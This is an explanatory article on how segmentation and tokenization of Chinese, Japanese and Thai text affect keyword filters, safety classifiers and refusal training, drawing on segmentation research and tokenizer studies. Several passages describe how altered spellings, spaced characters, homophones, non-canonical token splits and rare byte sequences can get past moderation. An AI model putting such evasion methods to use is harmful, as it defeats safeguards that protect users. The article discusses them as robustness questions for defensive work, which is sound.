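# How segmentation and tokenization affect moderation in Chinese, Japanese and other scripts written without spaces

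## Writing without spaces, tokens and automated moderation

Automated moderation uses software to find harmful text and then flag it, block it or decline to write it. The software processes text as characters, words or tokens, which are the pieces into which a language model splits its input. In English, a program can use the spaces between words to divide the text. Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese are written without spaces between words, so a program that moderates them has to place the boundaries itself or work without words.

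For decades, engineers handled the lack of spaces with word segmentation, which used dictionaries and statistics to divide text into words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly skip this step. They split text by rules derived from how often sequences of characters occur, and the resulting pieces often differ from what a Chinese or Japanese reader would call words. The question is whether this makes moderation in these languages worse.

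### Characters and words

A Chinese character nearly always stands for one syllable and usually for one morpheme, the smallest unit of a language that carries meaning, as Sproat, Shih and colleagues explain in *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*. Many words have two or more characters, and the average length is about two. Punctuation shows where clauses and sentences end, but the words within them are not separated, so readers use context to group the characters into words.

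Sometimes the context has to do all the work. The string 美國會不同意 has two ordinary readings:

- 美國 / 會 / 不同意: "the US will disagree". Here 美國 is "the US" and 會 is the verb "will".
- 美 / 國會 / 不同意: "the US Congress disagrees". Here 美 alone is short for "US", and 會 is the second half of 國會, "Congress".

In most sentences, one reading is more plausible than the others, but a program can still choose the wrong one. Sproat and colleagues give the example 日文章魚怎麼說, "How do you say octopus in Japanese?" The intended words are 日文 ("Japanese"), 章魚 ("octopus"), 怎麼 ("how") and 說 ("say"). But 日 is also an abbreviation for Japan, 文章 means "essay" and 魚 means "fish", so a dictionary also allows a reading that begins "Japan essay fish". A program needs some way to rank this reading, which a person never notices, below the intended one.

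Native speakers do not fully agree on word boundaries either. Sproat and colleagues asked six of them, three from Taiwan and three from mainland China, to mark every place where they might plausibly pause when reading 100 sentences (4,372 characters) aloud. Agreement between pairs of speakers averaged 0.76, where 1 would mean identical divisions. The test was small, and pauses are only a stand-in for word boundaries. Still, the disagreement means that any score for segmentation accuracy depends on whose divisions are treated as correct.

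Japanese writers combine several scripts in one sentence. They use kanji, which are characters borrowed from Chinese, for most nouns and the stems of most verbs and adjectives. The official list of kanji for common use has 2,136 characters. Hiragana and katakana are syllabic scripts with 46 basic characters each. Writers use hiragana for grammatical particles and word endings, and katakana mainly for loanwords and foreign names. For example, Tシャツを3枚購入しました ("I bought 3 T-shirts") contains a Latin T, シャツ ("shirt") in katakana, the hiragana particle を, a numeral, the kanji 枚 (a counter for flat things) and 購入 ("purchase"), and the hiragana ending しました.

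A change of script often falls on a word boundary, and Japanese readers use it as a cue, but a program cannot rely on it because the script can also change within a word. The verb 見る ("see") has a kanji stem and a hiragana ending, and Tシャツ ("T-shirt") switches from Latin letters to katakana. Writers can also choose between scripts for the same word. "Cute" is かわいい in hiragana and 可愛い with kanji, and the two spellings share only their last character.

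### How a language model cuts text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model computes on these numbers, not directly on characters or words. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries and OpenAI's GPT-4o has one of 200,019, according to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026).

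The most common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Suppose the training text consists of the lines 國會同意 ("Congress agrees"), 國會不同意 ("Congress disagrees") and 美國同意 ("the US agrees").

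| Step | Most frequent pair | Training text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 國/會/同/意; 國/會/不/同/意; 美/國/同/意 |
| Merge 1 | 同 + 意, three times | 國/會/同意; 國/會/不/同意; 美/國/同意 |
| Merge 2 | 國 + 會, twice | 國會/同意; 國會/不/同意; 美/國/同意 |

After two merges, the vocabulary holds the six original characters plus 同意 and 國會. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges or more. To divide a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and repeats the merges in the order it learned them. With this vocabulary, 美國會不同意 becomes 美 / 國會 / 不 / 同意, which fits the Congress reading, whatever the writer meant. If the training text had two more lines containing only 美國, that pair would occur three times and 國會 twice, and two merges would give 美國 / 會 / 不 / 同意 instead. The division depends on counts in the training text and is the same every time the string occurs. The division that a model's tokenizer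 normally produces for a text is called the text's canonical tokenization.

English text has a safeguard against such merges. Sennrich and colleagues did not count pairs that cross a word boundary, and later tokenizers keep a similar restriction through pre-tokenization, which first splits the text into chunks and allows merges only within a chunk. OpenAI's rule for GPT-2, which many tokenizers still use, treats an unbroken run of letters as one chunk. That chunk is a word in English, but in Chinese it is everything up to the next punctuation mark, so the end of one word can merge with the beginning of the next.

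The same rule fails in the opposite way for Thai. Many Thai vowels are signs attached to consonants. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, classes these signs as marks rather than letters, so GPT-2's rule breaks the text at each one. Regmi and colleagues compared this rule with one that keeps the marks inside the chunk. GPT-2's rule produced 9.02 times as many chunks for Thai, the highest ratio among the 26 languages tested, while the ratio for Chinese characters was exactly 1.00. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so more Thai training text cannot fix the problem. Thai is therefore an imperfect guide to Chinese, even though neither language puts spaces between words.

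Some tokenizers take more account of script. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) describes one that splits text wherever the script changes, so it divides 德国HYDAC电磁球阀 (a German HYDAC-brand solenoid ball valve) into 德国, HYDAC and 电磁球阀 before any merging.

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed an alternative called the unigram method, which starts with a vocabulary far larger than necessary and repeatedly discards the pieces whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. Each remaining piece has a probability, and the method divides a new text into the sequence of pieces whose probabilities have the highest product. MeCab, an older program for dividing Japanese into words, searches for the best division in the same way, according to *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022). Unlike the unigram method, MeCab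 uses a dictionary of real words.

Engineers had some evidence for leaving out word segmentation. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, released a program that trains either kind of tokenizer on raw sentences, and tested it on translation between English and Japanese. From English into Japanese, the system scored 21.62 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, when it learned from raw text, and 20.86 when a segmenter first divided the Japanese into words. From Japanese into English, it scored 29.55 without the segmenter and 29.85 with it, which was not a significant difference. These were small translation models trained on 440,000 sentences, so we can infer little about moderation from the result, but it shows why the extra work of segmenting each language came to look unnecessary.

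### Characters that become bytes

There are tens of thousands of Chinese characters, and a vocabulary that serves many languages cannot hold them all. When a character is missing, the tokenizer falls back on the bytes used to store it. UTF-8, the encoding that 98.5% of websites used in 2025, takes one byte for a basic Latin letter, three for most Chinese and Japanese characters and four for the rarest. The character 中 ("middle") is stored as the bytes E4 B8 AD. A tokenizer without an entry for 中 passes the model three tokens, one for each byte. None of them carries the character's meaning, since even the first byte, E4, is shared by 4,096 different characters.

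Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) sort tokenizers into two families in *UTF-8 Plumbing*. Byte-fallback tokenizers, including those of Google's Gemma 1 to 3 and Meta's first two Llama generations, have tokens made of whole characters and use single bytes for characters outside their vocabulary. Byte-level tokenizers build tokens by merging bytes. OpenAI has used them since GPT-2, and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models up to Qwen3 also use them. They usually encode a common character as one token and split a less common one into two or three. A token can also contain the last byte of one character and the first byte of the next. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, reports split characters separately by their length in bytes, because a disproportionate share of them are emoji or Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters.

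A model has to learn from examples how bytes fit together. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese and checked whether it could complete a character from its first bytes. Its general ability to predict text leveled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to produce valid byte sequences leveled off only after 4.2 billion. They also suggest, but did not test, that rare byte sequences might lead a model to produce output that gets past safety filters. Their experiments concern writing characters more than reading them.

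### Three kinds of moderation

A keyword filter compares text with a list of forbidden words or phrases and acts on a match. It can search for a string of characters anywhere in the text, or it can divide the text into words and compare whole words. In a script without spaces, these methods can give different results. A filter that searches for the characters 國會 ("Congress") finds a match in 美國會不同意 even if the sentence means "the US will disagree". A filter that compares words finds a match only if its segmenter separates 國會 as a word, which gives the reading "the US Congress disagrees".

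A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless. Developers train it on examples labeled by people or other models. It typically gives each text a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system blocks the text or sends it to a human reviewer. A classifier built on a language model receives text as tokens, so its input depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

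Refusal training teaches the chatbot itself to decline harmful requests, without an outside filter. Developers train the model on such requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for declining. The training requests are in their canonical tokenization, and usually more of them are in English than in any other language.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Chinese technical document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has separate headings for a keyword library, classification models and a bank of questions that test whether a model refuses. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration later issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*,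 a ChinaTalk explainer on the draft, describes political censorship as the standard's bottom line. A filter that uses this meaning of "harmful" can work exactly as a Chinese regulator wishes and still block speech that other countries protect.

### Measuring how well moderation works

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that a classifier flags 120 messages, 80 of them rightly. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Low precision means that the system silences innocent users, and low recall means that harmful text gets through. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

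F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier in the example has an F1 of 72.7 out of 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. The share of correct labels is a poorer guide when harmful messages are rare, since a program that flags nothing would label 90% of these 1,000 messages correctly.

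All of these figures measure accuracy on texts the testers chose, usually ordinary ones. They don't measure robustness, which is whether a classifier still gives the right label after someone alters the text. A user might put spaces between the characters of a banned word, replace a character with one that sounds the same, or write a kanji word in hiragana. People can still read the result, but the tokens change. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary Chinese may fail on text altered in this way, while a less accurate one may get only slightly worse.

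The way a text is split into tokens can also be altered without any change that a reader could see. Kudo lists five ways to split "Hello World" into pieces from one vocabulary, and the model receives each as a different sequence of numbers. A model has tokenization invariance if it behaves the same however the same text is split. Ordinary chatbot users have no direct control over the split, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer does.

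### The argument to be tested

The case that tokenization weakens moderation in Chinese and Japanese has three premises:

1. Tokenizers cut Chinese and Japanese text into more pieces than English text, or put the cuts in worse places.
2. A model reads text less well when it arrives in such pieces.
3. The poorer reading weakens moderation by more than the shortage of safety data in these languages explains.

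The premise about cutting contains two claims, and one can be true of a language without the other. Researchers measure the number of pieces with the token premium, which is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English translation, using the same tokenizer. Another common measure, fertility, is the average number of tokens per word, which is hard to calculate when word boundaries aren't marked. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and count tokens per 100 characters instead.

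Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, compared token boundaries with human word boundaries, using 2,255 sentences of Chinese news text that annotators had divided into words. They trained a plain byte-pair tokenizer on 70% of the sentences and tested it on the rest, counting a token as correct only if it began and ended exactly where a word did. Precision was 46.89, recall 51.96 and F1 49.30. When they first marked likely boundaries in the training text, using statistics on which characters occur together, F1 rose to 58.73. Commercial tokenizers learn from far more text, so these results do not apply to them directly. The annotators' guidelines also represent only one view of what a word is.

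A model can in principle read a sentence correctly even when the tokenizer cuts it in the wrong place, because it computes on all the tokens together. After 美 / 國會, it can still arrive at "the US will". Sennrich and colleagues observed that their translation models coped well with words cut into too many pieces. Hu and colleagues measured only boundaries and left the effect on practical tasks to later work. To show that misplaced cuts cause misreadings, an experiment has to change only the tokenizer and find a difference in how well the model performs.

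Lower moderation scores in Chinese and Japanese could also come from a shortage of training data. Developers have far more labeled safety examples in English, and a classifier that has seen few Japanese threats would miss such threats even with an ideal tokenizer. Poor tokenization and scarce data both lower the F1 score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them. Regmi and colleagues faced a similar problem when their tokenizer cut Nepali into too many pieces, which is usually blamed on too little Nepali text. They raised the Nepali share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%. Tokens per word changed by only 1.7% with GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule, compared with 33.9% with the corrected rule, so a shortage of Nepali text could not explain the excess tokens under GPT-2's rule. An equivalent test for moderation would train one classifier design on the same safety examples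 with two different tokenizers, then repeat the comparison with more examples.

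## How Chinese and Japanese text was divided into words before large language models

Before large language models, a segmenter usually had to divide Chinese or Japanese text into words before other programs could use it. If the segmenter misplaced a boundary, the error carried over into the translation, search or speech program that came next. Engineers therefore spent decades counting these errors and looking for their causes. Their results show roughly how often programs misplace boundaries and how often people disagree about where the boundaries belong.

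### Taking the longest word

The simplest segmenters used maximum matching, which needs only a dictionary. The program starts at the beginning of the sentence, takes the longest dictionary word that matches there, and repeats from the character after that word until it reaches the end. Sproat and colleagues called this the most popular way to deal with ambiguity in 1996, although in its basic form it ignores ambiguity.

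They discuss a sentence from earlier work by a researcher named Gan, 這匹馬路上病了, "This horse got sick on the way." Maximum matching handles it like this:

| Text left to divide | Dictionary words that fit at the start | Word taken |
|---|---|---|
| 這匹馬路上病了 | 這 ("this") | 這 |
| 匹馬路上病了 | 匹 (a counter for horses) | 匹 |
| 馬路上病了 | 馬 ("horse"), 馬路 ("road") | 馬路 |
| 上病了 | 上 ("on") | 上 |
| 病了 | 病 ("sick") | 病 |
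| 了 | 了 (marks a change of state) | 了 |

The rule has wrongly read 馬 ("horse") as part of 馬路 ("road"). In 這條馬路很少車經過 ("Very few cars pass by this road"), the same rule correctly picks 馬路. A reader can tell which word is meant from the counter, because 匹 goes with horses and 條 with long, winding things such as roads. Maximum matching uses only the characters ahead and the length of the words, so it misses this clue.

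Working from right to left would fix the horse sentence if the dictionary listed 路上 ("on the way"), because the program would take 路上 before it reached 馬. But changing direction only changes which sentences the program gets wrong. In 美國會不同意, the sentence with two readings, a left-to-right program always finds "the US" and a right-to-left program always finds "Congress". *MMSEG*, which describes a segmenter based on two variants of maximum matching, points out that such conflicts are common in Chinese because almost any character can be a word by itself and can also join others to form longer words.

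Sproat and colleagues tried to do better with statistics. They gave each word a score that was higher for rarer words, and chose the division with the lowest total. Their program divided the road sentence correctly but still failed on the horse sentence, because the scores for 馬 and 路 add up to more than the score for 馬路. Every extra word adds to the total, so a method that scores words one at a time tends to produce fewer, longer words, much as maximum matching does.

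New words cause a different kind of failure because they aren't in the program's dictionary. The name 林洋港 (Lin Yanggang, a head of Taiwan's Judicial Yuan) consists of characters that mean "wood", "ocean" and "harbor", and Sproat and colleagues' program left them as three separate words. Searching harder for names leads programs to mistake ordinary words for names. Another program they examined took 年 ("year") for a surname, which it occasionally is. In a test on 186 sentences, their own program found 81% of the personal names, but only 62% of the strings it marked as names were names.

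### Scoring words and joins in Japanese

Developers of Japanese segmenters reduced the bias toward long words by scoring both individual words and pairs of neighboring words. The best-known of these programs are JUMAN (Kyoto University), ChaSen (Nara Institute of Science and Technology) and MeCab. In *Morphological Analysis System ChaSen 2.4.0 User's Manual*, Matsumoto, Takaoka and Asahara (2007) call ChaSen a morphological analyzer, which means that it finds word boundaries and labels each word with its part of speech. The labels help it find the boundaries because nouns, verbs and suffixes differ in what can follow them.

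An analyzer first finds every dictionary word that occurs in the sentence. It arranges these words in a lattice, a network in which each path from beginning to end is one possible division of the sentence. It then adds up the penalties along each path and chooses the path with the lowest total.

A well-known example is 外国人参政権, "voting rights for foreigners". The intended division is 外国 ("foreign country"), 人 ("person", here a suffix), 参政 ("taking part in politics") and 権 ("right", also a suffix). But 人参 means "carrot" and 政権 means "government". If the dictionary lists only these six words, maximum matching divides the phrase into 外国, 人参 and 政権, which means "foreign carrot government".

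Suppose that joining a noun to a suffix costs 1, a suffix to a noun 2, and a noun to another noun 5. With invented costs for the words, the calculation runs as follows:

| Word | Word before it | Cost of the join | Cost of the word | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 外国 (noun) | none | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 人 (suffix) | 外国 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 人参 (noun) | 外国 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 参政 (noun) | 人 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 政権 (noun) | 人参 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
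| 権 (suffix) | 参政 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

Two paths reach the end of the text. The path through "carrot" totals 24 and the intended one totals 19, so the analyzer correctly chooses the intended one, which has the lower total. If the joins weren't counted, the totals would be 14 and 15, and the analyzer would choose the "carrot" path because it has one word fewer.

In a longer sentence, several candidate words can come immediately before the same word. The analyzer keeps only the best-scoring route to that word, because the words before it don't affect the score of what follows. This shortcut, the Viterbi algorithm, makes the search practical. A sentence with 20 separate two-way ambiguities has more than a million possible divisions, but the analyzer compares only a few routes at each point.

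The programs differed mainly in how their developers set the costs. JUMAN's developers set them by hand, while ChaSen's estimated them from counts in text that people had divided and labeled. In 2004 Taku Kudo, the developer of MeCab, worked with Kaoru Yamamoto and Yuji Matsumoto on a method that adjusts all the costs together, so that the correct path in each training sentence has a lower total cost than the other paths. They used a statistical model called a conditional random field, which researchers were also applying to Chinese at the time.

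A lattice of dictionary words has a gap wherever the text contains an unknown word. Japanese analyzers fill the gap by adding candidate words, often a whole run of characters in one script. This works well for a new loanword in katakana, but less well for a new word that mixes scripts or one written in hiragana, which is also used for the grammatical endings around it.

### Labeling each character

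In 2003 Nianwen Xue recast Chinese segmentation as a task of labeling characters. Each character receives one of four labels: it begins a word (B), continues one (M), ends one (E) or is a word by itself (S). For the horse sentence, the correct labels and the ones that match the output of maximum matching are:

| | 這 | 匹 | 馬 | 路 | 上 | 病 | 了 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | S | S | S | B | E | S | S |
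| Maximum matching | S | S | B | E | S | S | S |

The labels contain the same information as the word boundaries, but the program can now propose a word without first finding it in a dictionary. If it has learned that certain characters often begin surnames and others often end given names, it can mark off a name that was not in its training data.

Xue's program moved along the sentence and estimated the most likely label for each character from the characters around it. Peng, Feng and McCallum, in *Chinese Segmentation and New Word Detection using Conditional Random Fields*, pointed out that it ignored how the labels depend on each other. Such a program could, for example, label 馬 as a complete word and 路 as the end of a word that never began. A conditional random field avoids this by scoring the labels of the whole sentence together:

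P(labels given the sentence) = exp(score of those labels) / sum of exp(score) over all possible labelings

The score is a sum of the weights of features, which are patterns that may be present at a given position. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a feature applies when the previous character begins a word and the current one continues it and appears in a list of first names. Training raises the weights of features that favor correct labels and lowers the others. If the correct labeling of a sentence scores 3, one other scores 2 and the rest are negligible, the correct one has a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%.

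Features can refer to any part of the sentence, including the character two places back. A model could therefore learn that 路 rarely continues a word when 匹馬 comes before it, a clue that maximum matching does not use. Nobody has to write a rule about counters, but the training text must contain enough examples.

Peng and colleagues also used the probabilities to find new words. When the program gave a string more than a 90% probability of being a word, and the string wasn't in its word list, it added the string and divided the text again. In one case, a person's name occurred four times and the program divided it correctly only twice. After adding the name to its list, it got all four right. On a corpus in which 18.1% of the words were new, this second pass raised F1 from 79.2 to 84.9. On one with only 2.2% new words, F1 fell from 95.6 to 94.6 because the program added strings that weren't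 words.

### The SIGHAN contests

For a long time, researchers couldn't compare these methods fairly because each group tested its program on its own texts. Sproat and colleagues mention a program whose developers reported precision and recall above 99%, but counted only words already in its dictionary. In 2003 SIGHAN, the Association for Computational Linguistics' special interest group for Chinese, held a contest with shared texts and automatic scoring. *The First International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff* (Sproat and Emerson, 2003) reports the results of the 12 groups that took part.

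The organizers used four corpora, each divided into words by a different institution. Groups had about five weeks with the training text and then three days to divide the test text. In the closed track, they could use only the training text for that corpus. In the open track, they could also use dictionaries or any other material.

Sproat and Emerson also ran maximum matching twice on each test text. They set a lower reference point using a dictionary of the words in the training text, and an upper one using a dictionary of exactly the words in the test text, which no real system could know in advance.

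| Corpus | Training words | Test words missing from training | Maximum matching, training dictionary (F1) | Best closed-track system (F1) | Maximum matching, test dictionary (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica, Taiwan | 5.8 million | 2.2% | 91.5 | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| Peking University | 1.1 million | 6.9% | 86.7 | 95.1 | 99.5 |
| City University of Hong Kong | 240,000 | 7.1% | 86.7 | 94.0 | 98.9 |
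| Penn Chinese Treebank, US | 250,000 | 18.1% | 72.5 | 88.1 | 98.5 |

With a complete dictionary, even maximum matching made few mistakes. Sproat and Emerson concluded that ambiguities it couldn't resolve affected at most about 1.5% of the text. This may be an underestimate for other kinds of text, because the dictionary contained only the test words and so offered fewer wrong choices than a full one would. Still, most of the errors in the first run came from words missing from the dictionary, and ambiguity caused only a small share.

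The best systems handled unknown words much better than maximum matching did, but these words still accounted for a large share of their errors. Of every 1,000 words in the Academia Sinica test, about 22 were unknown. The winning system missed 14 of these and about 20 of the other 978. On all four corpora, unknown words made up 42% to 51% of the words that the best closed-track system missed. Their real effect was probably larger, because a program that misjudges where a new word ends also gets the next word wrong.

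When new words are rare, how well a system handles them has little effect on its F1 score. On the Academia Sinica corpus, Xue's system found 72.9% of the unknown words and the winner found only 36.4%, yet the winner's F1 was 96.1 and Xue's was 95.9. Xue's system would probably have been better for finding newly coined insults.

*The Second International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff* (Emerson, 2005) reports on a larger contest, with 130 sets of results from 23 groups. The top F1 rose to 97.2, and Emerson concluded that the technology had improved. But the top score came from a new Microsoft corpus that was easier than the others, since maximum matching with the training dictionary already scored 93.3 on it. On the three corpora used in both contests, the best closed-track scores rose from 94.0 to 94.3 for City University but fell from 95.1 to 95.0 for Peking University and from 96.1 to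 95.2 for Academia Sinica. The best open-track scores rose on all three. The test texts had changed, so small differences mean little, but much of the progress seems to have come from better dictionaries and more data.

Systems that labeled characters did well. Stanford's entry had the best closed-track score on two corpora and tied for the best on a third. It was a conditional random field, according to the paper titles in NLPExplorer's *SIGHAN*, an index of the workshop's papers. The National University of Singapore's entry used a maximum entropy model, the same type of classifier as Xue's, and led the open track on three corpora.

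Emerson still considered unknown words the most significant problem. Stanford's system was indeed more likely to miss them on the Microsoft corpus, where it missed 28% of unknown words and only 3% of known ones. But unknown words were so rare in that corpus that they made up only about a fifth of all the words it missed.

Neither contest tested segmenters on short strings with little context, such as search queries, or on a different kind of writing from their training text. Both reports recommended adding short strings to future contests, and Emerson also proposed adding tests on a different kind of writing. The comments and chat messages that moderators read are often short and informal, so a segmenter that scored 97 on edited text could do considerably worse on them.

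### Competing standards for a word

Each corpus in the SIGHAN contests followed its own definition of a word. China's national standard, GB 13715, divides 毛泽东 (Mao Zedong) into the surname 毛 and the given name 泽东. Organizers of earlier contests within China had accepted either this division or the full name as one word. The SIGHAN organizers accepted only the division used in the corpus being tested, so a program could lose points for an answer that would have been correct on another corpus.

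Peng and colleagues measured how much their program's score fell when they trained it on one corpus and tested it on another. On Peking University's test, it scored 94.1 when trained on the university's own text, but 84.4 when trained on Academia Sinica's text, which was five times as long. They attributed such drops to differences in segmentation policy. Vocabulary differences between Taiwan and mainland China may also have contributed, as may errors in converting traditional characters to simplified ones.

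Even a single standard is hard to apply consistently. One participant in the 2003 contest found that the Penn Chinese Treebank treated "20th century" as two words in the training text and one in the test, and "vice president" as one word in the training text and two in the test. Peng and colleagues' program scored only 84.9 on this test in the closed track, but 97.1 on a part of the training text that they had held out for testing. They blamed the inconsistent divisions, but the official test also contained many more words that were not in the training text, because it was mostly about Taiwan and the training text was mostly about mainland China.

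A program can score lower against a standard without getting the meaning of the text wrong. Emerson cites Fei Xia's comparison of three sets of guidelines, which found that most of their disagreements had little effect on how a sentence is interpreted. 毛泽东 refers to the same man whether it is treated as one word or two. The best division can also depend on its purpose. Sproat and Emerson note that a search engine and a program that reads text aloud may need different divisions.

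Ordinary readers differ from one another more than the guidelines do. Among the six people who marked possible pauses for Sproat and colleagues, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, and the closest pair was one reader from Taiwan and one from the mainland. Average agreement with the readers was 0.75 for the statistical program and 0.73 for maximum matching. The readers averaged only 0.76 with each other, so there was almost no room for improvement on this measure. Sproat and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wu and Fung, who compared a segmenter's output with the judgments of eight people. About 90% of its words were acceptable to at least one judge, but only 30% to all eight. An F1 of 97 in a SIGHAN contest therefore means close agreement with one institution's guidelines, which is easier to reach than agreement with readers in general.

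Japanese linguists dealt with this problem by defining two kinds of word. The National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics divides its main corpus of contemporary written Japanese into both short and long units. The institute's name, 国立国語研究所, is one long unit made up of four short ones: 国立 ("national"), 国語 ("national language"), 研究 ("research") and 所 ("institute"). について ("about") is three short units, but one long unit because it works as a single particle.

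Short units follow strict rules about how many basic elements may combine, so annotators can apply them consistently. They also let someone who searches for 国語 find it inside longer names. Long units keep names, technical terms and compound particles whole, which makes them better for comparing the style and subject matter of different texts. For a keyword filter, the choice of dictionary determines what counts as a word. UniDic, a dictionary for MeCab, uses short units and therefore divides text into more pieces than other common MeCab dictionaries (Hiraoka and Iwakura, 2023, *Tokenization Preference for Human and Machine Learning Model*).

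### From words to subword tokens

Neural networks gave engineers a new reason to avoid whole words. A neural translation model stores a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary, so the vocabulary must be limited, but a segmenter can keep producing new words. Early models replaced every word outside the vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol, which lost the word's meaning. Byte-pair encoding and the unigram method solved this by building rare words from smaller pieces.

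At first, the usual tools for making subwords required spaces between words, so engineers had to run a segmenter on Chinese and Japanese text before cutting the words into smaller pieces. In 2018 Kudo, who had written MeCab, and Richardson removed the need for a segmenter with their program SentencePiece. It treats a text as one stream of characters, including spaces. It replaces each space with a visible mark, ▁, so "Hello world." might become Hello / ▁wor / ld / . A program can then recover the original text by joining the pieces and turning the marks back into spaces. It needs no rule for putting spaces between English words and leaving them out of Japanese, and the developer needs no dictionary for either language.

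The resulting tokens can be longer or shorter than words. Hiraoka and Iwakura divided 10,058 Japanese quiz questions with several programs. MeCab with UniDic averaged 10.21 units per question, while SentencePiece averaged 8.03 tokens with the unigram method and 7.79 with byte-pair encoding. Both SentencePiece vocabularies had 64,000 entries and came from Japanese Wikipedia, so they could hold far more Japanese tokens than a vocabulary of the same size shared among many languages.

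One of the questions was ものを入れる容器をなんと言う? ("What do you call a container that holds things?"). Byte-pair encoding joined もの ("things") to the particle を, which marks it as the object. The unigram method, trained on the same text, left もの alone and joined を to the following verb, 入れる ("put in"). Neither ものを nor を入れる is a word under the short-unit or the long-unit standard.

Subword tokens ended the problem of words missing from the vocabulary, at least in a formal sense, because a tokenizer that can fall back on single characters or bytes can represent any name or newly invented insult. But it may still split 林洋港 into separate characters, as Sproat and colleagues' program wrongly did, and the model then has to recognize the name from context. The model also has to resolve any ambiguity that the tokenizer ignored, such as 馬路 in the horse sentence. Developers no longer have to choose between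 Peking University's and Academia Sinica's definitions of a word, because the tokenizer follows neither.

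## Keyword filters and word boundaries

One misplaced word boundary can determine whether a keyword filter blocks a message. The filter only checks for a match, whereas a language model can use the rest of the sentence to recover from a segmentation error. Filters that ignore word boundaries raise false alarms, while filters that rely on a segmenter miss banned terms when it makes a mistake.

### Searching for strings of characters

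The simplest filters use substring matching, which searches for a banned string anywhere in the text. This can block harmless phrases such as 24口交换机 ("24-port switch"), the name of a network device. Its words are 24, 口 ("port") and 交换机 ("switch"), but 口 and the first character of 交换机 together spell 口交 ("oral sex"). If that term is on the banned list, the filter blocks an advertisement for the switch.

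Chinese text has many places where a filter can accidentally match characters from two different words. Because words average about two characters, a text of 100 characters has about 50 words and 49 boundaries between them, so about half of its 99 pairs of neighboring characters span two words. Most of these pairs mean nothing, but a long list of short terms will match some of them. English filters have a similar problem inside words (the town name Scunthorpe contains a vulgar word), but spaces prevent most matches across two words.

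A filter with 10,000 terms would be slow if it searched the text separately for each one. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an algorithm that finds all the terms in one pass. It stores them in a prefix tree, where terms that begin with the same characters share a branch. iocoder's *敏感词* ("Sensitive Words"), a chapter in the manual of a Chinese software framework, describes a prefix-tree filter for nicknames, comments and private messages.

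With the tree alone, the program has to start a new search at every character. Aho and Corasick added fallback links for when the next character doesn't fit the current branch. Each link leads to the longest ending of the matched text that is also the beginning of a banned term. Suppose the list contains 口交 and 交换伴侣 ("partner swapping"):

| Character read | Place in the tree afterwards | Result |
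|---|---|---|
| 2 | start | |
| 4 | start | |
| 口 | 口 | |
| 交 | 口交 | match |
| 换 | 交换, by way of the fallback link to 交 | |
| 机 | start | |

No banned term starts with 口交换, but 交 also begins 交换伴侣, so the program continues by matching that term. It never rereads a character, and the search time depends mainly on the length of the text, not on the number of terms.

The Aho–Corasick algorithm also helps with chatbots, whose output arrives one token at a time. If one token ends in 口 and the next begins with 交, a filter that checks each token separately misses the term. Aho–Corasick finds it by storing only its place in the tree between tokens. But it finds exactly the same matches as 10,000 separate searches would, including the false alarm about the switch.

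### Comparing whole words

In English, programmers can keep a filter from matching a banned term inside a longer word by requiring a word boundary at each end of the term. *Censored pattern*, a discussion about the forum software Discourse, explains why this fails in other scripts. The standard test counts only basic Latin letters, digits and the underscore as parts of words, and finds a boundary where one of these meets any other character. It never finds a boundary between two Chinese characters, so the filter misses a banned term in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Counting Chinese characters as letters wouldn't help, since a whole clause would then be one word.

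Users of an open-source Chinese filter discussed the same difficulty in a 2024 thread, *22b、2bc、sbc这些都无法通过配置匹配到空*. One asked for the filter to treat an unbroken run of letters and digits as a unit, so that it would find "bc" in "a bc d" but not in "abbcc". Someone replied that longest matching was impractical for Chinese because the words run together, and that the usual practice was to find the shortest match first, then screen the results again or issue a warning. A list of exceptions was another option, but someone would have to enter each one by hand, and every new banned term could cause new errors.

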